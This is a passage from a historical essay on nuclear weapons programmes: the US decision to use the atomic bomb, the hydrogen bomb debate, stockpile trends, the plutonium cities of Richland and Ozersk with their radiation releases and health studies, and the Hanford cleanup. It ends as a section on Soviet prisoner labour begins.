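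The Allies learned gradually that Germany was not close to having a bomb. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German work was not leading to one. In January 1944 Groves agreed that a German bomb was unlikely, but he would not treat the conclusion as final while it might still be wrong. Stimson told House leaders in February that the country was probably in a race with the enemy, and by June he was describing the race in the past tense. In November Alsos, an Allied intelligence team, reached the university at Strasbourg, where its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, went through the papers of German physicists. He concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to have one in a reasonable time. Groves continued to insist on complete proof until the following spring.

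His caution made sense, since a mistake could have led to the loss of a city. It also meant that officials never had to admit that the original reason for the project was gone.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British mission at Los Alamos, asked to leave in late 1944, when he learned that the Germans had given up their bomb project. In a passage from a 1985 essay, quoted by Miller (2005) in *leaving manhatten project*, he explained that he had wanted a bomb only so that the Allies could threaten retaliation, and had never imagined using it. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from the same essay, describes a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Before Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos showed James Chadwick, the head of the British mission, a file alleging that Rotblat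 planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat easily disproved the allegation when Chadwick told him about it, but the intelligence chief still forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was leaving.

No physicist other than Rotblat left on ethical grounds. He wrote that the most common reason for staying was curiosity about whether the calculations were correct. Others hoped that the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, or feared for their careers, and he thought that most had no moral scruples about the work. This is one man's judgment, made forty years later. The order to keep quiet is more revealing, because it prevented scientists who shared his doubts from learning that he had acted on them.

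The project's leaders had considered Japan as a target well before Germany was beaten. In May 1943 Groves, Bush, Conant and two other officers discussed where to use the first bomb. Most favored a Japanese fleet at Truk, in the Pacific, partly because they thought the Japanese would learn less than the Germans from a bomb that failed to explode. In September 1944 Groves had the Air Forces form a special group of 1,750 men to practice dropping atomic bombs, according to the historian Barton Bernstein's essay *The Atomic Bombings Reconsidered*. In April 1945 Groves wrote that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan". Makhijani finds this phrase puzzling.

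Groves's phrase oversimplifies. The 1943 discussion was a brief item at the end of a long meeting, and Groves himself recalled that in December 1944 Roosevelt asked him whether he could bomb Germany as well. Still, the record supports a weaker version of his claim. Fear of Germany explains the haste, but the project's leaders had been considering an attack on Japan for two years before Germany fell. Countering Germany mattered most to scientists like Rotblat, and that purpose ended with Germany's defeat.

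### Was anyone asked to decide?

Roosevelt or Truman could have stopped the work, and Stimson could have advised it. Congress could have refused the money if more than a few members had known what it was for. Under a wartime agreement, the United States and Britain each needed the other's consent to use the bomb, so Britain could veto its use but not its construction. At least one person on the project asked Truman to stop it. O. C. Brewster, an engineer with the contractor Kellex, wrote to him on May 24, 1945, arguing that the work should end now that the German threat was gone. Stimson read the letter and passed it on, but the work continued. The German surrender did not change the plans for Japan, and Bernstein found only one high official in Washington, Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson, who asked afterward whether it might.

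Truman's first full briefing, on April 25, lasted no more than 45 minutes, according to Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility*, although Groves had brought a 23-page report full of unfamiliar material. Truman kept interrupting and complained that he didn't like to read papers. In the much shorter *Memorandum discussed with the President* (1945), Stimson took a wider view, warning that the United States could not keep its monopoly and that the weapon might one day destroy modern civilization. Yet even Stimson started from the expectation that the bomb would be finished within four months, and he asked the president to think about controlling it afterwards.

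Stimson then set up the Interim Committee, a group of officials and scientific administrators, to advise on wartime publicity and postwar policy. doc.surf's *Interim Committee* notes that the group also advised on military use, although its terms of reference did not specifically include it. On May 31 the members agreed that the best target would be an important war plant that employed many workers and was closely surrounded by workers' houses. They also recommended an attack without warning. The next day they met executives from DuPont, Tennessee Eastman, Westinghouse and Union Carbide, according to Gosling, and on June 6 Stimson reported the committee's conclusions to Truman.

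Some scientists in Chicago objected. In June, a committee under James Franck, with Szilard as a major contributor, sent Stimson a report that opposed a surprise attack and proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island. The Franck Report predicted that an arms race would begin in earnest no later than the morning after the first demonstration, and argued that using the bomb on Japan would make international control much harder. Oppenheimer, Compton, Lawrence and Fermi, the Interim Committee's scientific advisers, nevertheless recommended early military use after the United States had informed its main allies. The Interim Committee reaffirmed its position on June 21. One of its members, Under Secretary of the Navy Ralph Bard, then wrote a memorandum asking that the United States warn Japan first.

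In July Szilard circulated a petition that about 68 project scientists signed. It asked Truman to publish detailed surrender terms and to consider the arms race that using the bomb might start, but it did not rule out military use. Truman had already left for Europe and never saw it. The petition and the Franck Report both assumed the bomb would be built and argued over what to do with it, whereas Rotblat had objected to building it at all. Both documents are nonetheless often remembered as attempts to stop the project.

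Historians disagree about Truman's role, as Burr (2005) shows in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*. Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin hold that he made a real choice between kinds of diplomacy and warfare. Bernstein thinks Truman never questioned the assumption that the United States would use the bomb. Robert Norris calls Truman's decision "a decision not to override previous plans". Groves had said something similar in an interview in the early 1960s, when he explained that people wrongly imagined a formal paper in which the president ordered the bombing of a particular place.

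Norris's description fits best, because Truman overrode the plans twice. He backed Stimson in taking Kyoto off the target list, and on August 10 he stopped further atomic bombing. Groves had just reported that another plutonium bomb would be ready ahead of schedule, and Marshall wrote on the report that the bomb was not to be used on Japan "without express authority from the President". Truman told his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. The Air Forces could drop the first two bombs as long as he did not object, but after August 10 they would have needed his explicit approval for a third.

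Truman may also have misunderstood what he was allowing. On July 25 he wrote in his journal that the target would be "a purely military one" and not women and children. Wellerstein thinks he sincerely believed this, while Bernstein and other historians say he may have been deceiving himself. Either way, this is an example of what the philosopher Günther Anders called the Promethean gap, the distance between what people can produce and what they can imagine or feel about its effects.

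### Four reasons for going on

The documents from 1945 most directly support the view that Truman and his advisers wanted to end the war. Groves (1945), in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, stated that the bomb should win the war more quickly and save American lives. On June 18, as the fighting on Okinawa was ending, Truman reviewed plans to invade Kyushu on November 1. Alperovitz argues that Truman had other ways to get a surrender. Joseph Grew, the acting secretary of state, had urged him to let Japan keep its emperor, and intercepted cables showed Tokyo looking for Soviet mediation. But in the same cables Japan's foreign minister rejected unconditional surrender, and the historian Herbert Bix thinks a promise about the emperor would probably not have been enough. History News Network reports Bernstein's judgment that no available alternative would have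 ended the war as quickly. Even if Bernstein is wrong, Truman could have misjudged the alternatives and still have wanted mainly to end the war.

There is also good evidence that officials hoped to gain an advantage over the Soviet Union. In May Stimson compared the American position to "a royal straight flush" and called the bomb a "master card" in diplomacy. Truman told a former ambassador that he wanted to delay talks with Stalin until July, when the first test was due. On June 6 he and Stimson discussed what Moscow might concede over Poland, Romania, Yugoslavia and Manchuria in return for a nuclear partnership. Alperovitz treats such motives as decisive, but according to the Association for Asian Studies' *Historical Inquiry and the Public Memory*, most historians now accept Bernstein's view that intimidating the Soviets was a "bonus". The order of events supports Bernstein, since the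 bomber group had started training eight months before Stimson wrote about the master card. The bonus could still have mattered, because it gave officials one less reason to hesitate.

The people who would have to account for the project's cost worried about it. In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, Patterson (1945) told Stimson in February that getting money from Congress while protecting the secret had been "a constant problem". Groves was relieved in April when Truman showed no concern about the cost. This worry may explain why nobody wanted to cancel the project in May, when the first bomb was only about three months away. These papers contain no proposal to destroy a city to justify the cost, and a successful test in the desert would already have proved that the money had produced a working weapon.

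Officials never had to weigh these reasons against one another because they assumed that the United States would use the bomb. The silence of every high official except Patterson and the lack of a presidential order are good evidence of this assumption. Later accounts made the process look more deliberate. Truman drafted a speech in December 1945 saying that he and Stimson had weighed the decision "most prayerfully", and Wellerstein (2013), in *The Decision to Use the Bomb*, shows that public argument about the bombings began almost at once, well before Stimson published his defense in 1947. Most likely, the assumption kept the work going, and the war with Japan gave almost everyone sufficient reason not to question it.

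### Momentum and reverse adaptation

The American historian Thomas Hughes studied how electric power networks grew. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) explains his concept of technological momentum, in which a large technology acquires inertia once it is in wide use and becomes difficult to displace, partly because engineers have built up specialized knowledge around it. Money, careers and institutions add to the inertia. But in American Heritage's *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, Hughes calls technology quite tamable, and the interviewer cites his finding that nervous town councils held up electrification in Victorian England for years. On this theory, a system keeps going until someone opposes it, and the opposition has to be stronger as more people and money depend on the system.

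The bomb project had plenty of momentum by the summer of 1945. According to a telegram that Truman saw on July 24, one bomb of the tested type would be ready around August 6, a second around August 24, perhaps three in September, and seven or more in December. The factories would supply these bombs whether or not anyone had reconsidered using them. But the war with Japan was also a reason to build them, so the events of that summer don't show how far the project continued because of its momentum and how far because of the war.

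The two years after the war are a better test, because both enemies had surrendered. Spending fell sharply in 1946. The American government's declassified count gives two bombs at the end of 1945, nine in 1946 and 13 in 1947. Trouble with the Hanford reactors held back production, so the low numbers do not prove a lack of ambition. Still, they show that momentum kept the plants and the laboratory open but did not by itself produce a large arsenal. The stockpile grew quickly only as relations with the Soviet Union broke down, reaching 50 bombs in 1948 and 170 in 1949.

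The political theorist Langdon Winner made a stronger claim in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He used the term "reverse adaptation" for cases in which people adjust their ends to suit the means they already have, instead of choosing an end and then finding the means, as in ordinary accounts of technology. He argued that a very large system needs a predictable environment, so its original purpose, or the public's freedom to choose a new one, can become an obstacle. He listed five forms of reverse adaptation.

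| Form of reverse adaptation | Winner's example | How well it fits the bomb program |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling the market | Large firms absorb suppliers or sign long contracts with the state | Poorly: the government was the only customer and owned the plants |
| Controlling the regulators | The Army Corps of Engineers can "write its own ticket" | Well in wartime, when the few informed legislators could not check what they heard; less well after 1946, when a committee had a legal right to know |
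| Finding a new mission | NASA looks for projects after the moon landings | Partly: Germany's defeat removed one mission, but leaders had discussed bombing Japan since 1943 |
| Creating the need it serves | Power companies advertise appliances that use more electricity | Better for the 1950s, when plentiful bomb material encouraged new kinds of weapon |
| Finding or creating a crisis | The Defense Department announces a "gap" between American and foreign arms | Mixed: the Soviet test of 1949 was real, but the supposed Soviet lead in missiles a decade later was not |

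Winner admitted that these patterns were not universal and that people still choose means to suit their ends. He also wrote as if the system itself made plans, though he meant the combined behavior of everyone in it. This makes his theory harder to test, because a historian needs to know which official proposed the new mission and who agreed to it. His most useful observation for the Cold War is that the military establishments of two countries can each justify their growth by the other's activities, in what he called "the perfect circle", while people inside either country see only a reasonable response to an enemy.

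### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. The Atomic Energy Commission reviewed its whole program as a result, according to its memorandum in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*. The most important choice was whether to build the hydrogen bomb, then called the Super. An ordinary atomic bomb would supply the heat and pressure to fuse deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, probably with some tritium, an even heavier form, to help start the reaction. Deuterium was cheap and designers could keep adding more, so the only limit on the size of the explosion was what an aircraft or ship could carry. The commission wrote that it could not make the final decision itself.

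The Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to begin an "all-out" effort to build a hydrogen bomb. The committee met on October 29 and 30, 1949, and none of the members present endorsed the proposal (General Advisory Committee, 1949). They gave the project a better than even chance of success within five years, but only full tests could show whether a design worked. They expected the weapon to be hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs but were unsure whether it would do more damage for the money. They argued that because it could not be used only against military sites, it would go much further than the atomic bomb toward a policy of "exterminating civilian populations". The majority thought the existing atomic stockpile would be enough to answer a Soviet hydrogen bomb.

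The eight members present disagreed about how firmly the United States should commit itself to not building the weapon. Oppenheimer, Conant and four others wrote that nobody should ever produce it. Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge against developing it. They thought the United States could probably detect a violation without inspectors, because a serious program would have to include a test. In testimony printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer conceded that the majority statement "opposed the program" itself, although people often describe the committee as opposing only a crash program. He also said that members had told the commission their opposition could not be permanent and unqualified.

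On January 31, 1950, Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue. The United States tested its first full-scale device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a bomb with some fusion fuel in August 1953 and one comparable to the American design in November 1955.

Technological momentum explains the decision to pursue the hydrogen bomb, or Super, less well than it explains the decision to continue the bomb project in 1945. Oppenheimer, Conant and Fermi had helped to build the atomic bomb and had as much invested in the field as anyone, yet they opposed the Super. The government's official advisers also argued against it in writing, which they had not done about the atomic bomb when Germany fell. But the advisory committee's report did show momentum of another kind, since its members wanted the weapons program to grow in a different direction. Before discussing the Super, the committee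 asked the commission to study more plants for bomb material, recommended greater efforts on battlefield atomic weapons, and warned against dismissing projects because they were expensive.

The case that Truman's decision on the hydrogen bomb was a real response to the Soviets is strong. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, the physicist Herbert York places the decision after the Communist takeover in Czechoslovakia, the Berlin blockade and the revolution in China as well as the Soviet atomic test. The committee's majority had also thought it was not certain that the Soviets would succeed within a decade, and they took about six years. York nevertheless judged the committee's advice basically correct. Its best argument holds despite the mistake about timing, because the United States had about 300 atomic bombs in 1950 and the Soviets had a handful, so it could have waited for evidence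 of a Soviet program without being defenseless. Truman therefore had more than one reasonable way to respond.

### The rise and fall of the stockpile

Weapon counts allow a test over a longer period. The American figures below come from the government's declassified counts, with those for years after 1950 rounded, and the Soviet and Russian figures are outside estimates.

| Year | American warheads | Soviet or Russian warheads |
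|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 299 | About 5 |
| 1960 | 18,600 | About 1,600 |
| 1967 | 31,300 | About 8,000 |
| 1986 | 23,300 | About 40,000 |
| 2023 | 3,700 | About 4,500 |

During the 1950s the American stockpile grew more than sixtyfold, and it ended the decade at over eleven times the Soviet total. The Soviet threat explains why the United States wanted nuclear weapons, but it does not easily explain why it built so many. Winner's idea that a system creates the needs it serves helps explain the number. Once the factories could supply thousands of warheads, the armed services found uses for them in artillery shells, depth charges and air-defense missiles. There was a military argument for some of these, since the United States and its European allies were relying on nuclear weapons to offset the larger Soviet army, so not all of the American lead in warheads is evidence of momentum.

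The decline of the American stockpile is much harder to reconcile with a machine that grows for its own sake. President Lyndon Johnson announced in January 1964 that the country would cut production of enriched uranium by a quarter and shut down four plutonium reactors. The stockpile peaked three years later and had fallen by about a quarter by 1986, while the Soviet one grew roughly fivefold. The opposite trends also count against the idea that Washington simply matched Moscow warhead for warhead. Some of the fall reflects better technology. The services retired older battlefield and air-defense weapons while adding more accurate long-range missiles that could each carry several warheads, so the total could fall without making the arsenal less dangerous.

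The steepest cuts came after the Cold War. The United States had about 22,200 warheads when the Berlin Wall fell in 1989, and by 2023 it had cut that number by more than four fifths. The timing gives some support to Mumford's argument that the threat of war held the megamachine's parts together, but the cuts contradict his other claim, that expansion had become an end in itself. Hughes's more modest theory fits the whole record better, because presidents could slow the program and eventually reverse it, but the United States still kept over 3,700 warheads more than thirty years after the Soviet Union dissolved.

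## How did the secret plutonium cities win their residents' consent?

The growing stockpiles depended on plutonium factories, whose workers handled dangerous material for decades and kept quiet about it. Hanford, in Washington State, made the plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb and went on to produce nearly two thirds of the plutonium for American weapons. The Soviet Union began building its counterpart, Mayak, in the southern Urals in 1946. Each plant's permanent staff had a city beside it, Richland at Hanford and Ozersk at Mayak. In *Plutopia* (2013), the historian Kate Brown argues that the residents of both cities gave up political rights and a safe environment in return for an unusually comfortable life.

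This is very close to Mumford's magnificent bribe, but a claim about two towns is easier to check than one about a whole civilization. Brown set out to explain why people in the towns kept silent. In an interview, Carnegie Council's *Plutopia* (2017), she said she had found only one whistleblower at Mayak in four decades, a KGB agent, and that nobody at Hanford spoke out until the 1980s.

### Richland

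Planners housed Hanford's operators apart from its construction crews. Scientists had warned that operators could not safely live within ten miles of the production areas, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Richland Town Site*. Officials also did not want the operators, who knew details of the secret work, mixing with the crews. The operators got a new town, while the crews lived in tents, barracks and trailers at a temporary camp.

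Groves wanted the new town to be spartan. In *Richland's Alphabet Houses*, Thompson describes how Edward Yancey, a DuPont vice president, argued with Groves for more than a year that skilled staff needed decent houses. Groves later admitted that his concern for morale was "not entirely altruistic", because employees could easily find jobs in Seattle or Yakima, where life was more pleasant. So Richland's comforts, whether or not they were a bribe, began as a way to keep employees from quitting, and DuPont had to persuade Groves to provide them.

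The town's architect drew up 22 lettered house plans, and DuPont assigned them by rank. Chief supervisors and their superiors could have detached houses, while operators and foremen got duplexes or prefabricated houses that let in the dust. Janitors and laborers could not live in Richland. Brown describes the residents as working-class families who suddenly enjoyed a middle-class life, but Harrington, Helfenstein and Ross, in *Growing Up in Richland*, say that DuPont admitted only permanent white-collar employees. The housing rules suggest that Brown is right about the operators. The town was also almost entirely white, and Brown says that no African Americans or Mexican Americans lived there until 1951.

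The government owned every house. In 1944 rent was $33 to $70 a month, coal, water and electricity were free, and DuPont replaced the light bulbs. After the war General Electric took over from DuPont, and the Atomic Energy Commission from the Army. Time's *The Atom Model City* describes a town of 24,000 people with no slums and no local taxes, where officials watched the merchants' prices and the government covered an annual deficit of a million dollars.

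Richland had a mayor and a council, but they had no power. When the mayor, a young atomic chemist named David McDonald, caught some children stealing his peaches, they told him their teacher had said that everything in Richland belonged to the government. In his first public speech, he told 45 citizens and a brass band that the local government could be called "a benevolent dictatorship". The council then passed an ordinance to appoint a dogcatcher and require leashes, but nothing happened because the commission's lawyers had to consider it first. Still, McDonald could make his speech and a national magazine could report it, neither of which would have been possible in the Soviet Union.

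People in Richland also knew someone was watching them. One former resident remembered an FBI agent across the street who monitored the neighborhood. Another recalled that she and her siblings could never ask their father where or when he worked. Doctors regularly told residents that the plutonium stayed safely on the site and was less dangerous than their household appliances. Meanwhile, children swam in the Columbia River downstream of the reactors and noticed warm spots, probably from the cooling water.

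### Ozersk

Brown says that Soviet planners copied the closed city, with its barbed wire and passes, from Los Alamos. Richland controlled who could rent a house but had no fence. Ozersk had a fence, gates and guards, and Soviet maps did not show it. Until the mid-1950s, most Ozersk residents could not leave even for a vacation. The city's security rules favored Russians and Ukrainians, and managers did not hire the Bashkirs and Tatars who lived nearby.

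Those who got in lived far better than their neighbors. Brown says they earned about 30 percent more than other workers in the area, their schools had teachers with doctorates, and their shops received the same supplies as the leadership in Moscow. The state owned the housing. According to the Wilson Center's *Plutopia*, a summary of a talk Brown gave in 2013, Stalin assured Igor Kurchatov, the physicist in charge of the Soviet bomb, that the country was "not so poor that a few can't live well". The city had no local Communist Party organization, so its residents lacked even the limited political life that other Soviet citizens had.

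Each city therefore broke its own country's principles. Richland's residents could not own their homes, and Ozersk's were privileged in a state that preached equality. Brown rightly emphasizes this symmetry, but she tends to pass over the fact that an unhappy family in Richland, unlike one in Ozersk, was free to leave.

### The workers who got the risks without the houses

Both plants had jobs that would give a permanent employee too much radiation. Managers moved staff off such jobs when their badges showed a high dose, Brown says, and gave the work to others. At Mayak, soldiers and prisoners from the Soviet camps dug trenches in radioactive soil and repaired contaminated pipes. Hanford used soldiers and migrant laborers, many of them from minorities.

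Tens of thousands of temporary workers came to the two plants to build or to clean up spills. According to HistoryLink, Hanford's expansion after 1947 was the largest peacetime construction project the United States had yet attempted, and it had its own camp in North Richland. Brown says that nobody monitored the temporary workers, who often received the heaviest doses and then left with whatever they had swallowed or breathed in. Without dose records, nobody can confirm that their doses were the highest. But the plants did monitor permanent staff, so the lack of records was a choice, and it makes the people most likely to have been harmed the hardest to study.

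### What the plants released

Reactors that make plutonium also produce highly radioactive waste. To extract the plutonium, workers dissolve the fuel in acid, which releases gases, including iodine-131. The iodine settles on grass, passes into cows' milk and collects in the thyroid gland, especially in children. It loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so a quarter of it remains if workers leave the fuel in a pond for 16 days, and less than one part in 2,000 remains after the recommended 90 days.

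During the war, Hanford processed fuel early because the Army was in a hurry. In December 1949 it deliberately processed fuel about 16 days old to test how well instruments could trace the plume. This "Green Run" is usually explained as an Air Force effort to learn how to detect Soviet plutonium plants. Mayak processed such "green" fuel for years.

The table's iodine total comes from the Health Physics Society, and its two river figures come from Brown. The figures for the Green Run and the 1957 explosion are the usual estimates. A curie is 37 billion radioactive decays a second.

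| Release | Material | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Hanford, to the air, 1944–1957 | Iodine-131 | 740,000 curies |
| Of which the Green Run, 1949 | Iodine-131 | About 8,000 curies |
| Hanford, to the Columbia River, at the peak | Mixed waste | 19,000 curies a day |
| Mayak, to the Techa River, 1949–1951 | High-level liquid waste | 3.2 million curies |
| Mayak, tank explosion, 1957 | High-level waste | About 20 million curies, a tenth of which left the site |

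The Green Run, the most notorious event in Hanford's history, accounted for only about one percent of the iodine the site released. Most of the rest came from ordinary production, which supports Brown's argument that these were disasters by design.

Mayak's managers poured waste into the Techa when they ran short of storage tanks. About 28,000 people lived downstream, where they drank from the river, washed in it and watered their farms with it. Nobody warned them. On September 29, 1957, the cooling failed on one of the plant's waste tanks, and the dried-out salts inside exploded. The wind blew the cloud northeast, away from Ozersk and over farming villages, and the authorities eventually moved about 10,000 people. The Soviet government did not admit to the explosion until 1989.

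Brown's best-known figure is that each plant released about 350 million curies, almost four times as much as the Chernobyl accident of 1986. This comparison is unreliable. She puts Chernobyl at 50 to 100 million curies, but the later international estimate, which includes short-lived gases, is nearly 380 million. Adding up curies also counts a gas that blows away in hours the same as strontium that stays in bone for years, and waste in a trench the same as waste in milk. Chernobyl released roughly 50 million curies of iodine-131, more than sixty times as much as Hanford. The plutonium plants were very dirty, but her ratio is a poor measure of how many people they made ill.

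### What the health studies found

Congress ordered a study of Hanford's iodine in 1988, according to CDC's *Summary of the Hanford Thyroid Disease Study Final Report*. The last releases had occurred more than thirty years earlier. The researchers took a sample of all children born from 1940 to 1946 to mothers living in seven counties of eastern Washington, and in the 1990s doctors examined 3,440 of them for thyroid disease. The National Academies' *Review of the HTDS Draft Final Report* explains that the team estimated each person's dose by asking parents where the child had lived and how much milk the child had drunk, then combining the answers with a reconstruction of the releases. The researchers then checked whether people with higher doses had more thyroid disease.

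They found that the share of people with each kind of thyroid disease was about the same whatever the dose. CDC's *HTDS Guide* cautions that this does not prove the iodine was harmless, only that any added risk was probably too small for the best available methods to detect. One reason for caution is that parents were trying to remember milk from half a century earlier, and random errors in their recall make a real link between dose and disease look weaker. The study also covered only the thyroid, so it does not show what happened to Hanford's workers or to people who ate fish from the Columbia.

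The evidence of harm is much stronger on the Techa, where doses were higher. *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents* reports that cancer deaths between 1950 and 1982 were more common among riverside villagers than among unexposed people in the same region. Leukemia increased with dose, and later analyses attributed about 20 of 50 leukemia deaths to radiation. Soviet doctors also diagnosed what they called chronic radiation sickness among villagers on the upper river.

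Ostroumova, Preston and colleagues (2008), in *Breast cancer incidence following low-dose rate environmental exposure*, followed almost 10,000 women from the Techa villages. Their average dose was 0.04 gray of absorbed radiation, about what a patient gets from a few abdominal CT scans. The researchers found a significant linear relation between dose and breast cancer incidence. This is much better evidence than a rise in the villages alone, because breast cancer was becoming more common all over Russia in these years.

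Mayak's own workers form a separate cohort, which *Incidence and Mortality of Solid Cancers in People Exposed In Utero* defines as people who started work between 1948 and 1982 at the reactors, the chemical and plutonium works, or the water and repair plants. This definition would normally leave out the soldiers and prisoners. Researchers have linked the plutonium in the workers' bodies to cancers of the lung, liver and bone, so the privileged residents of Ozersk were not safe either.

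Brown's health claims go further than these studies. She says that 97 percent of people in the Techa communities have some chronic health problem, and that the communities have very high rates of cancer and many birth defects. The 97 percent figure means little without a comparison, since chronic complaints are also common in poor villages with no plutonium plant upstream. She also describes "cancer shadows" along the lower Columbia and accuses government scientists of designing studies that would find nothing. That accusation is harder to dismiss, because an official at the National Cancer Institute told her that to ask about radiation and cancer during the Cold War would have been "to go political". She is also right to discount the healthy-looking statistics that doctors quoted to residents, because young families with good food and free clinics should be healthier than average wherever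 they live.

Her critics have mostly not answered her figures. Rocky Flats Facts' *Plutopia* objects chiefly that she disapproved of making plutonium, which does not refute them. *Atomic Frontier Days*, by John Findlay and Bruce Hevly, offers a more serious alternative. According to History News Network, this history avoids both the triumphal and the purely antinuclear story of Hanford, and sets the plant within the growth of the towns around it.

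### What residents did when they had a choice

In 1955 Richlanders voted three to one against becoming a self-governing city, according to Time's *Cities Goodbye to All That*. Many liked the existing arrangement. One longtime resident claimed that if his lawnmower broke, he could call General Electric and have a new one delivered.

On July 15, 1958, residents voted again and approved self-government by 2,932 to 724, according to HistoryLink. That is about four to one, although Time reported five to one. Between the votes, Congress had required the government to hand over the town within five years, and tenants had received the first option to buy their houses. Most of those who bought paid about as much each month as they had in rent. In 1955, voting for self-government had looked like giving up a cheap house for an uncertain tax bill, but by 1958 the handover was coming anyway and many voters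 owned their homes.

Money alone cannot explain the vote, because the new city expected its revenue to fall $250,000 short of a $2.5 million budget. Some families had already moved to nearby towns to own a home and have neighbors who did not work for General Electric. The first mayor, Pat Mettil, said that Americans "had a right to make their own mistakes". Still, the vote gave residents control only over local matters such as dogs and garbage collection. They could neither tax nor inspect the plant, which lay outside the city limits.

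By contrast, Ozersk's residents voted to keep the fence and the guards after the Soviet Union collapsed, and the city is still closed. By then they could read about the explosion and the contaminated river. They could also see wages and public order deteriorating elsewhere in Russia, and the fence now kept outsiders away.

### How well does the bribe fit?

Reward is the best explanation of why people stayed. Workers at the Hanford construction camp served the same war under the same secrecy, yet the site had to replace a fifth of them every month. The comparison is rough because construction jobs are temporary anyway, so housing was not the only difference. But Groves and DuPont knew why workers left and concluded that patriotism would not keep skilled staff in bad houses. The Ozersk vote also points to reward, because by then neither ignorance nor the KGB could explain it.

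Residents' patriotism was nonetheless sincere. For years Richland held a festival called Atomic Frontier Days, with floats that read "We're Here to Stay". Pride in the work made it easier not to ask questions. Fear mattered more in Ozersk, where early residents could not leave and workers who talked about their jobs had to worry about the secret police. A theory based on reward alone would not explain this difference.

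Ignorance does explain why people accepted the danger. The earlier test for telling a bargain from a bribe was whether workers knew what they were making and could leave without losing more than the job. After August 1945 Richland's residents knew what they were making, and they could leave, although they would lose their house as well as the job. But they did not know the risk, and the people who told them not to worry worked for the same enterprise. The bargain was dishonest about the risk, however good the schools were. Ozersk in its early years fails the test on every count.

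Mumford's phrase therefore fits both cities quite well, and Ozersk better than Richland. But he described a bribe that offered everyone the same abundance, whereas these cities were attractive partly because so few people could get in. A Richland father knew that he could not provide for his family as well anywhere else. Mumford's theory also explains little about the laborers, soldiers and villagers who took much of the risk and received no bribe. And he would not have expected the American government to stop subsidizing Richland, as Congress did in the middle of the Cold War. Hanford went on making plutonium for nearly thirty years beside a self-governing town whose residents could own their homes.

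### The waste that remains

Hanford stores its worst waste, 56 million gallons, in 177 underground tanks. About a third of the tanks leak, and at least a million gallons have escaped into the ground, according to Spokane Public Radio's *Hanford nuclear cleanup gets federal budget bump* (2026). Crews had emptied only about 24 of the 149 older, single-walled tanks by June 2026, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Feds say they have way to clean up nuclear waste site faster*.

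The plan is to melt the waste into glass. The original legal deadline for finishing was 2019, but the plant did not start until October 2025, and it has begun with the less radioactive portion. 610 KONA's *Hanford Waste Treatment Plant (VIT) Celebrates Treatment Milestone* reports that the plant had processed just over 250,000 gallons by October 12, 2026, less than half a percent of the waste in the tanks. The plant processed 39,000 gallons that September and must reach 170,000 a month by October 2028.

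The Department of Energy wants to set some of the waste in grout, a kind of concrete, and ship it out of state. In Walsh's *A call to accelerate Hanford cleanup now*, the federal official in charge of the cleanup claims that this would cut disposal costs from about $1,200 a gallon to under $50. Washington State has agreed to grout waste from 22 tanks but opposed a further proposal in May 2026, saying that there will be no steady surplus of prepared waste to grout once the glass plant is running fully. A new system for preparing waste, described in 610 KONA's *New Hanford Breakthrough Treatment Will Triple Tank Cleanup Speed*, would weaken that objection if it works. The department announced the groundbreaking on November 2, 2026, and expects to be able to prepare 3.6 million gallons a year, while the glass plant can take 2 million.

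Crews at Mayak finished filling in Lake Karachay, the plant's most radioactive dump, in 2015. The plant still reprocesses spent nuclear fuel. Hanford's $3.2 billion budget for fiscal 2026 is its largest ever, but it is about half of the $6.15 billion the state calculates it needs. The Washington State Department of Ecology's *Cleanup Catchup* (2025) projects that, with full funding every year, the cleanup will end by 2086, 143 years after construction began.

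## How far did the Soviet bomb and rocket programs depend on prisoners?

Prisoners helped build the plutonium plant near Ozersk and the town itself, whose residents lived much better than their neighbors. Prisoners also mined uranium, and a few designed aircraft and rocket engines under guard. Of all the modern programs, the Soviet ones come closest to the pyramid labor that Mumford described, so they are the best case for examining what forced labor contributed.

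### Beria's committee

On August 20, 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin's war cabinet, the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945), put all atomic work under a Special Committee of nine. Lavrenty Beria, its chairman, headed the NKVD, the ministry that ran the secret police and the labor camps. Only two members, Kurchatov and Pyotr Kapitsa, were physicists. A First Main Directorate under Boris Vannikov, until then the minister for munitions, would run the institutes, mines and factories day to day.

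The Special Committee decided how much money, labor and material the directorate needed, and the state planning agency had to include it in the national plan. The directorate did not have to register its staff with the financial authorities. Nobody could interfere in its work, or ask for information about it, without special permission. Groves had relied on cooperative legislators for this kind of privacy, while Stalin granted it by decree. Stalin also put Beria in charge of spying on foreign atomic programs. Beria therefore controlled the builders, the scientists and the stolen documents, which he could use to check what the scientists told him.

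Medvedev writes in *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag* that Stalin signed all the final decisions himself, even some that looked trivial, because his signature made other ministries cooperate. Artemov (2020), in *Nuclear Project in the National Economic Planning System*, argues that giving the project such priority disorganized the rest of the economy, though he sees no other way it could have got what it needed. The Soviet bomb program therefore fits Mumford's idea of central command better than the Manhattan Project does. The Soviet program was also at least as secretive as the American one. The top-secret order that founded its weapons laboratory, *Soviet Council of Ministers Resolution, Establishing Design Bureau No. 11* (1946), uses "jet engine" as a code name for the bomb.

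### How many prisoners, and what did they do?

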